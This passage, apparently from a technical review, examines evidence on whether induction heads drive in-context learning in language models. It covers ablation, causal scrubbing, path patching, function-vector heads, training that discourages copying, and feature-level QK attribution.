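If induction heads drive in-context learning, one might expect a model that forms them earlier or more strongly to learn better from its prompts. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by adding copying exercises to the training data of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or mixed both directions. At first, half of the natural texts followed an exercise, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. At each size, all versions used the same amount of computation as a model trained on natural text alone.

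They tested few-shot learning on 14 standard benchmarks and measured perplexity on natural text, where lower is better:

| Parameters | Benchmark average, natural text only | Benchmark average, best version with exercises | Perplexity, natural text only | Perplexity, forward exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 22.7 | 22.5 | 21.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.5 billion | 23.6 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 17.9 |
| 1 billion | 24.2 | 24.3 | 14.1 | 14.9 |

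The exercises made almost no difference to the benchmarks and worsened perplexity at every model size. On 19 simpler tests, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, results were similar at the two smaller sizes, but the largest model did clearly better when trained on natural text alone. Sabry and Belz conclude that inducing a mechanism doesn't mean a model will rely on it. Removing the strongest induction heads harmed the natural-text models most. They take this as a sign that the exercises produced spare copies of those heads.

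The evidence on the largest models is weaker than this conclusion suggests. At the two smaller sizes, the exercises produced slightly more induction heads, and produced them in earlier layers. But at 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had 12 heads with positive induction scores, against 6 for the model trained on forward exercises, and its early peaks were also higher. The natural-text model also did better on the simple tests, so this comparison can't show that extra induction activity fails to help. The exercises also displaced natural text, which could account for some of the damage at every size.

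Fittschen and colleagues found a clear benefit from induction heads when they measured earlier in training. They trained a donor model on 100 million words of English, then replaced its tokenizer, embeddings and output matrix with new ones, which removed everything tied to its vocabulary. When they trained it again on different English text, its perplexity after 10 million words was 45 per cent lower than that of a model starting from random weights.

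To find out what had survived, they copied parts of the donor into a random model and trained that for 30 million words. They also did the reverse, replacing the same parts of the donor with random weights. The figures are shares of the donor's advantage:

| Parts | Advantage when copied into a random model | Advantage left when replaced in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| first layer | 14% | 30% |
| first layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
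| first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% | 6% |
| the same six circuit heads without the first layer | 15% | 59% |

The induction circuit, including the first layer, is thus enough for most of the head start. The evidence that the six heads are necessary is weaker than the 6 per cent figure makes it look, because replacing the first layer alone removes 70 per cent of the advantage, and later layers may depend on that layer for many things besides induction.

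The circuit was then built by hand in a randomly initialized model, using a few statistics from the donor model but none of its weights. Three heads in the first layer copy each token's identity into a fixed part of the residual stream, and the first MLP writes the same vector at every position. With rotary encoding, a head whose queries and keys are constant can attend by distance alone, so two previous-token heads use this constant vector to attend one position back. Four induction heads match the current token against the tokens that the previous-token heads pass on. Before any training, these four heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.74 to 0.81.

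After 30 million words, the hand-built model reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the donor and 88.4 for a random start, so it had 102 per cent of the donor's advantage over the random start. This is unusually direct support for the two-head explanation, because a circuit built from that explanation did as well as one produced by training. The result also makes it unlikely that the donor's advantage came from leftover knowledge of English.

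The random model formed its own induction heads after 15 to 30 million words, and by 300 million words the donor's lead had shrunk to about 1 per cent. This may be why Sabry and Belz found so little benefit at the end of training. Even their smallest model was trained on 2.6 billion tokens, far more than an ordinary model needs to form induction heads.

At 300 million words, the best starting point was a donor that was trained on an artificial language of brackets and had no induction heads. Starting from it gave a perplexity of 32.2, compared with 32.9 for the English donor and 33.2 for a random start. Fittschen and colleagues measured only perplexity, so the models may still have differed in how well they learned from context.

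## Evidence from removing and replacing parts of the model

The simplest way to find out what a head contributes is to remove it from a trained model and measure what the model then does worse. But this can't show why the head attends where it does, even if the head proves essential. To test a proposed explanation, researchers leave the head in place and change the information that reaches its queries and keys.

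An experimenter can remove a head by setting its output to zero, replacing it with the head's average output over many texts, or resampling it, which means using the head's output from one other text. Zeros may give later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so some of the damage could come from the unusual input rather than the loss of the head. Resampled outputs are realistic, but they carry information from the other text.

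### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 series of posts by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, turned resampling into a test of explanations. Any explanation of a mechanism implies that most of what happens in the model is irrelevant to that mechanism. For example, if an induction head's keys depend only on the previous-token head, replacing everything else that feeds the keys with activations from another text should hardly change the predictions. Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes every replacement that an explanation permits and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

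The researchers used a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. From attention plots, they picked out one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. They ran the model on web text but scored only its predictions after certain tokens, where knowing what followed earlier copies of the same token usually helps predict what comes next. They did not check whether induction would give the right answer in each case.

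On these predictions the model's loss was 0.160. When the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text while the rest of the model ran on the real one, the loss rose to 0.213. The gap of 0.053 is what the two heads contribute, and the score of an explanation is the share of the gap that it recovers:

recovered = (0.213 − loss after the replacements) / 0.053

An explanation scores 100 per cent if the replacements do no damage, and 0 per cent if they do as much damage as feeding the heads entirely the wrong text.

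### The textbook account recovers 35 per cent

In the standard two-head account of the circuit, an induction head's queries come only from the current token's embedding, its keys only from the previous-token head, and its values only from the attended token's embedding.

Redwood Research tested each claim separately. For the queries, the researchers kept the current token's embedding and took the output of every first-layer head from the other text. This recovered 51 per cent of the gap. The same replacement for the values recovered 90 per cent. For the keys, they used a stricter test. They kept only what the previous-token head carries from the position just before, and took that head's attention weights from the other text so that the head could not adjust its attention to the real text. This recovered 79 per cent. All three replacements together recovered 35 per cent, which corresponds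 to a loss of about 0.194.

The account of copying was nearly right, and most of the error was in the account of where the head attends. The largest error was on the query side, which looks easy because the current token's embedding is already available. The researchers described the experiment to some of the people behind the original induction-head paper and asked them to guess the figure, and their guesses were roughly right.

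The researchers then revised the account step by step. The figures are percentages of the gap recovered:

| What may reach the induction heads from the real text | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit only | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| All first-layer heads, with attention weights from the other text | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| The same, with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
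| The same, with four first-layer heads left untouched for queries and keys | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Last three tokens, with three of those heads treated as attending only to the current token in the queries | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

### What each revision taught

The first revision accounted for the fact that first-layer heads often attend partly to their own position. Such a head writes a fixed transformation of the current token's embedding, so the token's identity reaches the second layer in several versions, and training would be expected to fit the induction heads' weights to all of them. Other first-layer heads may also attend partly to the previous token, so the designated previous-token head may not be the only source of the keys. Letting all these heads contribute, but only with attention weights taken from the other text, raised the total from 35 to 62 per cent. The induction heads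 still compare the current token with an earlier one, but they read token identity from more sources than the textbook circuit includes.

The next revision widened the window from one token to three, which raised the total to 76 per cent. Queries could now draw on the current token and the two before it, and keys on the attended token and the two before that. This model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so at a second "urs" the head can now use the fact that "D" came before "urs" both times. The researchers tried other windows and found that three tokens for both queries and keys was the smallest that captured nearly all of the gain. This is better evidence than a composition score that the head matches on several tokens, but it doesn't establish the exact rule. The extra tokens might strengthen a match, or they might help determine which attended tokens the head copies.

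The replacement procedure itself caused part of the remaining shortfall. Three first-layer heads tend to attend to every copy of the current token. In one text about American politics, such a head attended from "Democratic" to all the earlier instances of the word. First-layer heads read plain embeddings, so attending to an earlier copy has the same effect as attending to the current token. But attention weights taken from another text point to the positions of that text's copies, which hold unrelated words in the real text. The researchers therefore left these three heads and the previous-token head entirely unchanged when computing queries and keys, and the total rose to 91 per cent.

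The researchers then tested a more specific version, because this one allowed four heads to do anything at all. The new version treated the three copy-seeking heads as if they attended only to the current token when computing the queries, and took any difference between that and the heads' real behaviour from the other text. It recovered 86 per cent overall and 97 per cent on the queries, so almost everything these heads add to the queries is the identity of the current token.

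The vaguer version scores higher because an explanation loses marks only for what it treats as irrelevant. One that treated nothing as irrelevant would score 100 per cent without explaining anything. The rise from 76 to 86 per cent is therefore more impressive than the rise from 76 to 91, because it came from describing three heads more accurately rather than from treating more of the text as relevant.

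Some of the rest arises because the previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". After "a" or "an", it often attends further back. The researchers made a short list of such exceptions and replaced the head's attention only with attention from a position of the same type, exceptional or ordinary. This raised the total from 86 to 89 per cent.

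These percentages come from one tiny model, tested on tokens chosen to suit induction. The researchers note that the percentages are lower when the test covers all tokens.

### Path patching

They also come from an average loss, in which errors can cancel. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) discusses an article about a musician in which "Newport Folk" appears before "Newport Jazz". At the second "Newport", an induction head favours "Folk", so a model whose induction heads work badly predicts "Jazz" better than the original does. In an average, that accidental gain offsets a loss elsewhere, although the explanation has failed to reproduce the model's behaviour in both places.

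Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood Research, therefore took the absolute change in loss at each token before averaging. They studied a two-layer model that matches the earlier one, including the numbering of its heads. They used path patching, which treats a model as a set of routes from the input tokens to the output. When one component feeds several others, the method makes a separate copy of it for each. A first-layer head's output can then come from the real text where it feeds a query and from another text where it feeds a key. They scored the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 texts.

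On this stricter measure, the textbook circuit explained 28.2 per cent of the induction heads' effect. This rose to 48.6 per cent after adding what all first-layer heads read at the current position, the attended position and the one before it. A window long enough to match three tokens gave 55.2 per cent. These figures are not comparable with those from causal scrubbing, but the same corrections helped in both studies.

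They looked for what was still missing in the words where the explanation did worst. These included "Newport" and "Bat" (the first part of the musician's surname), at points where a name was about to come up again. They proposed that one of the two induction heads also does what they call parroting, which means attending to tokens of a kind that often recur, whatever the current token is, and copying them. Names recur far more often than most words, so copying them is a sensible guess even without a match. Allowing for parroting brought the total to 73.5 per cent.

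Their results on selected tokens agree with this. Before they added parroting, the explanation accounted for about 76 per cent of the effect where induction is helpful, but only 46 per cent where it helps to copy an earlier token for any reason. The head's attention thus has at least two causes, and induction is only one of them. A study that used only repeated random tokens would not detect parroting, because no random token is more likely to recur than another.

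A high score in such a test means that the chosen routes are sufficient, but the model may also use others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a vote among identical voters. Any majority is enough to predict the outcome, so an explanation that mentions only a bare majority scores perfectly but leaves out nearly half of the voters.

### Removing heads from small models

The other line of experiments tests what a model can no longer do without its induction heads, so it is directly relevant to the majority hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues. They again measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between token 50 and token 500.

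"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports more than 50,000 ablations in models of one to six layers, each removing a single head at a snapshot taken during training. In the small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change until the end of training. The results for small models with MLPs pointed the same way, but the paper rates them as only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most of the in-context learning.

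They gave two reasons for the lower rating. The first is that in a model without MLPs, in-context learning has to be roughly the sum of the heads' contributions, but with MLPs it can also come from heads and MLPs acting together, in which case the damage from removing a head is a poor measure of its share. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives an example from Pythia-70M, a later small model, where removing the strongest induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41 and removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The second reason is that removing one head shows only its marginal effect. If two heads do the same job, removing either may change little.

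Removing most of the other heads seemed to improve in-context learning, as measured by the drop in loss between the two positions. Olsson and colleagues suggest this is because many tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge or from the context. Damaging that knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute, so the drop in loss grows even as the model gets worse.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations on its largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Larger models have more heads to remove and each run takes more compute, so the total compute needed grows faster than model size. The evidence for those models consists of correlations over training and some examples of what individual heads do. One head that copies random sequences also worked on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line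 pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65 per cent of its attention went to earlier lines of the right type. A head like this could plausibly learn a task from examples, but nobody had tested this by removing one.

### Removing heads from larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed the 1 or 3 per cent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They replaced each removed head's output with its average. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

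They measured few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several solved examples followed by a new case. In the letter tasks, the model had to label sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" if they followed a pattern and as "Bar" if they were random. In the word tasks, the label depended on categories, so that a fruit followed by an animal might be "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession "Bar". No example in the two-label word tasks shared a matching word with the new case, so exact matching would not have been enough. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ten examples in the prompt, or 20 for the four-label task:

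| Model and task | All heads | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters repeat | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters repeat | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
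| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Without 31 of its heads, Llama-3-8B did little better than guessing at distinguishing repeating letters from random ones. Guessing gives about 50 per cent accuracy on the two-label tasks.

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved performance on ordinary language tasks compared with none. When Llama judged whether sentences were subjective, removing 1 per cent of its heads cut this gain by 63.8 per cent if they were induction heads and by 11.8 per cent if they were chosen at random. When it judged the sentiment of film reviews, removing the induction heads cut the gain by 113 per cent, so the examples now made performance worse. But on hate-speech detection, removing induction heads from Llama did not reduce the gain much more than removing random ones.

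To test whether the heads' attention pattern was responsible, they also left the heads in place but blocked each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones. This usually did about as much harm as removing the heads in Llama, and more in InternLM. InternLM's accuracy on repeating letters fell to 61.2 per cent with 3 per cent of its heads blocked, against 72.5 per cent with the same heads removed. One likely reason is that a blocked head has to attend to something else and writes the wrong information, whereas a removed head writes a harmless average.

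Doan and colleagues later ran similar tasks on Llama-3.1-8B and found an even steeper drop in performance. Removing one induction head made little difference, but removing three or more cut the share of patterned inputs that the model labelled correctly by about 76 percentage points on the letter tasks and by 53 to 63 points on the word tasks. However, removing three heads also made the model better at labelling random letter sequences, so part of the change may be a shift towards answering "no pattern". With more heads removed, the model produced broken text. When an ablation damages a model this badly, a low score is weak evidence about in-context learning in particular.

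### Function-vector heads

Other heads may be doing some of the work credited to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Researchers find these heads by a test in three steps:

1. Average each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming the capital of a country.
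2. Give the model prompts for the same task with the answers shuffled among the examples, so that the examples teach it nothing.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

A head's function-vector score is this rise, averaged over tasks. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. In most of the models Yin and Steinhardt tested, adding this vector to a prompt with shuffled answers restored most of the lost accuracy. The vector gives the model the task directly, so the prompt doesn't need to contain a passage the model can match and continue.

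The study covered 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score did not overlap at all. In the others, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. Yet the typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of heads, and the typical induction head ranks similarly high on function-vector score. Removing the top induction heads will therefore probably remove some heads that also carry function vectors.

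To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, they removed the top induction heads that were not also top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads now lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing the function-vector heads still lowered it a lot, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

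The order was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the drop in loss between token 50 and token 500. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this drop more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt think studies disagreed mainly because they used different measures, and less because the two kinds of heads overlap or because studies focused on small models.

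Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison in three models of about 3 billion parameters and confirmed both results. They also plotted the damage by position in the text, which helps to explain the reversal. After the first few tokens, the damage from removing function-vector heads stays roughly level, while that from removing induction heads keeps growing. If removing some heads raises the loss by 0.1 nats at both token 50 and token 500, the difference in loss between the two positions doesn't change. This measure of in-context learning therefore doesn't reflect those heads' contribution, however useful they are. In the model with ordinary layers, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads even late in the text.

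In the other two models, induction heads eventually mattered more for late tokens. One was a "grown" model that started training with four layers and gained the rest by duplication. The other ran one block of layers twice. Ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the grown model descended from two heads in its original layers. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends on how its layers were built as well as on its size.

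The tasks matter too. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the right answer was a label such as "Foo" that the prompt had already used several times, so a head that copies from similar examples could supply it. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as naming capitals, usually call for an answer that isn't in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt did not separate their results by whether the answer was in the prompt, and they attribute the earlier findings to heads that do both jobs. Those heads and the difference in tasks could each be part of the explanation.

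### Training a model not to copy

Induction heads might still be necessary for few-shot learning earlier in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many heads that became strong function-vector heads had first scored highly on induction and then lost that ability. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the opposite change, and they speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that such heads might do both jobs throughout, with their induction scores falling only because their attention becomes more varied. Removing heads from a fully trained model can't show which explanation is right.

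Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, intervened in training instead. They trained a billion-parameter model under a rule they call Hapax, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. When a pair of adjacent tokens had already appeared in the text, they left the prediction of the second token out of the loss. This excluded the predictions that the induction rule could get right, which were 31.7 per cent of the total. Predictions that the rule would get wrong still counted, so training discouraged copying.

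| | Ordinary training | Hapax training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads with prefix-matching scores above 0.8, of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy on 34 tasks that require more than copying | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A control model whose training ignored the same number of predictions, chosen at random, still continued random sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, so having fewer predictions to learn from did not cause the loss of copying.

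The 34 tasks included translating words and naming capitals. With standard prompts, the two models did about equally well overall. In such prompts, the right answer sometimes appears by chance as the answer to one of the examples. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the models differed clearly on 28 tasks, and the Hapax model did better on 26 of them. The ordinary model had evidently been copying answers from the examples. On three tasks with whole sentences as inputs, its accuracy fell from 39.2 to 4.7 per cent without the right answer there to copy.

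Both models acquired the ability at about the same time, and function-vector heads developed under Hapax too, so this kind of few-shot learning does not require many strong induction heads to form suddenly. A weaker form of the stepping-stone idea remains possible, because Hapax did not eliminate prefix matching. One head still scored above 0.8, and others attended to the right place less strongly. Of the ten heads that matched prefixes best, six made the matched token *less* likely, so the model may have kept some of the attention pattern while dropping the copying. Accuracy was also low, at about 20 per cent, and larger models with harder tasks might behave differently, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

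Şahin and colleagues also re-examined the drop in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In the ordinary model, this drop suddenly grew larger, as it had in the original study. When they counted only tokens that the induction rule could not predict, the sudden increase disappeared, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The sudden improvement that first suggested the majority hypothesis was therefore largely an improvement in copying.

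### What is left of the majority hypothesis

The hypothesis holds for the small attention-only models where Olsson and colleagues had their strongest evidence. In a November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues write that the ablations showed induction heads play a causal role in those models, and that the mechanism in larger models is more complex.

In larger models, how much induction heads matter depends on how in-context learning is defined. If it means how much better the model predicts token 500 than token 50, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads, the only other kind these studies compared them with. This does not show that induction heads account for most of the improvement. The effects of removing different groups of heads need not add up to the total, so a large drop after removing one group can't be read as that group's share.

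Most people now use "in-context learning" to mean picking up a task from a few examples. In that sense, the hypothesis is probably false for models above a billion parameters. Function-vector heads matter more in those models, and a model can learn tasks this way with very little induction. Induction heads probably remain important when the answer is a label or phrase already in the prompt.

A defender could fairly object that ablations guided by random-token scores miss any head that matches only loosely, and that the hypothesis always included loose matching as well as literal copying. But this objection doesn't support the claim about few-shot learning. A function vector still works when the examples in the prompt are useless, so the model isn't then finding a similar case and copying what came next, even loosely.

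Olsson and colleagues named other mechanisms as the most compelling alternative in large models, but they expected these to form during the phase change, alongside induction heads. In the Pythia models, function-vector heads formed much later. This timing fits better with another warning from Olsson and colleagues, that the mechanisms behind a constant score could change during training.

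## Evidence from features: what the query and the key have in common

Some heads that copy random tokens also do things that a rule about identical tokens cannot explain. Olsson and colleagues described three induction heads from their largest model, which has 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. One repeats earlier text word for word. Another works on passages that appear in English, French and German, and attends from a word in one language to the word that should come next in an earlier version. The third is the head that picks out earlier lines of the same type, such as those pairing a month with an animal. On random tokens, the three heads scored as follows:

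| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Line types | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copier has the lowest prefix-matching score of the three heads. The translation head has a low copying score. When translating, it often attends to the right word without directly raising the probability of the right prediction. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output first. The line-type head attends from "January bird" mainly to "April fish" and largely skips "grey bird", even though "grey bird" also contains the word "bird".

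Olsson and colleagues suggested two reasons why one head might both copy literally and match more loosely. Literal copying could be a special case of a more general rule, because the earlier word most similar to "cat" is another "cat". Alternatively, the head might copy literally when it reads token embeddings and match more loosely when it reads the output of earlier layers, where a French word and its English equivalent may have similar vectors. In both cases the query and the key would share a property, such as a meaning or a line type, and a shared token would be only one example. They could not check this because they had no good way to interpret the weights of a model with MLPs.

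### One route for tokens and another for words

A head that copies one token at a time is poorly suited to translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words. Each prompt contained a string of random tokens, a word of several tokens, the same random string again, and then only the word's first token. For example, one tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", so the prompt for that word ended with "w".

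They also made a corrupted prompt with different tokens in the first half, so it had no earlier "waxwing" to copy. They took one head's output at the last random token of the intact prompt, inserted it at the same position in the corrupted one, and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose one position later. A head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of "w" there, so a rise for "ax" suggests that the head has fetched the whole word. The head's concept-copying score is this rise averaged over 1,024 names and phrases. For a token-copying score, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

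The two scores were uncorrelated, and few of the top heads on one were also top heads on the other. Some heads raised the probability of the second token in a random string, but the largest such effect was less than a third of the largest effect for real words. The high concept-copying scores therefore do not come from heads that copy any two tokens in a row.

Token-copying and concept-copying heads also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token-copying heads attend to "window" and concept-copying heads attend to "ane". The causal mask prevents the vector at "window" from containing information about the later tokens, so the meaning of the full word can first appear at "ane". The division is not strict, since the third-best token copier in this model also attends to "ane".

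Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the top heads of each kind with averages. The model read a list of ten words and had to continue a second list that copied the first, translated it or changed it in some other way. Without the concept-copying heads, Llama-2-7B became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Without the token-copying heads, it failed to copy nonsense but could still translate. It could still copy English words in both cases, presumably because either kind of head is enough. The results were similar in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B and less clear in Pythia-6.9B, and the separation was weaker for words that are a single token.

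With 32 token-copying heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated. It dropped the phrase "not without pleasure", changed "in many cases" to "many times" and moved "opalescent light" to the end. After the same treatment, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension.

The concept-copying heads seem to carry a meaning that the model can express in any language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept-copying heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. In both Llama models, however, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function-vector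 score, so the two groups overlap.

These results give some support to the objection that ablations guided by random-token scores miss heads that match loosely. A concept-copying head attends to the end of a word, and random tokens don't form words. The experiments show where such heads attend and what they carry, but they don't show what the query and the key have in common.

### Writing a score as a sum of pairs

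Kamath and colleagues addressed that question with QK attribution. The method starts from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. At position i,

x_i = sum over a of f_a d_a + b + error_i

Here d_a is the direction of feature a and f_a is how strongly the feature is active. The bias b is the same everywhere, and the error is whatever the dictionary misses. The key position has the same form, with strengths g_c for its features. Substituting both sums into the formula for an attention score gives

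score(i, j) = sum over pairs (a, c) of f_a g_c (d_aᵀ W_QK d_c) + terms containing a bias or an error

The bracket depends only on the weights. It measures how strongly the head matches feature a in the query with feature c in the key. Ranking the terms by size shows which pairs of features affect the score most. There can be many terms, since 50 active features at each position make 2,500 pairs.

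As an example, take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". An induction head at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally". With invented numbers, its score might break down like this:

| | Key: name of an aunt or uncle | Key: any first name | Key: bias and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: current token is "Aunt" | 3.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Query: bias | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
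| Query: error | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The nine entries add up to a score of 5. The largest, 3.0, could be the product of a query feature of strength 2, a key feature of strength 3 and a bracket of 0.5. The second largest, 0.9, involves no query feature, so it represents a constant preference for names.

We can also use the table to predict the effect of an intervention. Deleting the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" from the key removes the first column, which lowers the score to 1.5. If one other name in the text scores 2, and we ignore all other tokens, the weight on "Sally" falls from 0.95 to 0.38.

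### What the circuit graph left out

Kamath and colleagues wanted QK attribution to fix a limitation of the attribution graph, an earlier tool that diagrams a model's computation on a single prompt. The graph's nodes are active features, and its edges show how much each feature contributes to later ones. Researchers freeze the attention patterns when they build these graphs so that the contributions add up. For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the graph had a strong edge from the token "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it could not show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting" because the patterns were frozen.

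The graph also lacked any record of which heads carried an edge, and without that one doesn't know whose scores to explain. For an edge from feature s at one position to feature t at a later position, one layer up, the contribution of a single head is

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) × attention from t's position to s's position

where a_s and a_t are the strengths of the two features and v_s and v_t are their directions. Kamath and colleagues call this the head loading. It works only for edges that cross one layer. Between features several layers apart, information can pass through any chain of heads, and with ten heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, five layers already allow about 161,000 routes.

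They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. The drawback is that effects passing through an MLP are no longer linear, so the graph may describe little beyond the particular prompt.

### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the prediction. Their attention scores combined a general match that favours any name with a specific match that favours names of aunts and uncles.

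To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, and changed only what those heads' keys received from "Sally". When they removed the features for the name of an aunt or uncle, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The OV circuits still received "Sally" in full, so the loss must have come from attention. This is a more specific test than removing the heads, because it changes only the supposed cause of the attention.

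The match is looser than the one in the textbook circuit, where the query encodes "Aunt" and the key encodes "the previous token was Aunt". A feature shared by aunts and uncles cannot by itself distinguish Aunt Sally from Uncle Bob. If both were in the text, the head would presumably need another match to attend to the right one, but this prompt doesn't test that.

The earlier step of the circuit also looks different at the level of features. In this step, a head moves the information that "Aunt" came before "Sally" to the position at "Sally". In the basic account, this is a previous-token head, which needs only positional information. But Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads mostly matched "first name" in the query with "title preceding a name" in the key, where titles include "Aunt" and "Mr." The heads would then attend to "Aunt" at least partly because it is a title. Kamath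 and colleagues left out the effect of position, but they expect it to matter when a text contains several titles, since "Sally" should attend to the nearest one.

Several matches can also contribute to an attention score at once. When Kamath and colleagues changed the name to "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended the prompt at the second "Mary", the model predicted "Sue". Part of the attention score came from pairing "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key, which is the ordinary induction rule. Another part came from the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" in both the query and the key. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little.

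The mixed pairs contribute little, which shows that the head makes at least two separate comparisons. If it read only one direction in the query and one in the key, each entry in the table of pairs would be the product of a query number and a key number. If both matching pairs then contributed 2, the two mixed entries would have to multiply to 4, so they could not both be near zero. Kamath and colleagues found further independent terms, including a constant preference for names, and they call even the two-part account a dramatic oversimplification.

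This adds to the causal-scrubbing result that induction heads use about three tokens on each side. A head can use more context by adding up separate matches, so one missing match may weaken its attention without eliminating it.

### Choosing an answer and checking a statement

For the multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, QK attribution suggests that the heads attended to option B because earlier layers had marked 1945 as correct, not because it was the middle option. The key side contained a "correct answer" feature, which interacted with the query bias and with query features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the context requires an answer.

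To check this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features at option B and, in some runs, added them at A or C. They report that these tests validated the mechanism. It is less clear how the model came to mark 1945 as correct. The feature seemed to arise from a combination of "1945, in the context of the end of the war" and features from the question, but error terms prevented them from tracing it further.

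In another case, attention did part of the reasoning. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when the colour was red. Kamath and colleagues found that the difference lay in which heads carried information from "banana". The features at "banana" that fed the answer did not differ in any way that would explain the two outcomes, and there was no clear sign that the model recalled the colour of a banana and compared it with the stated colour.

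They call one group concordance heads and the other discordance heads. Both compare the colour in the query with "banana" in the key, but with opposite signs:

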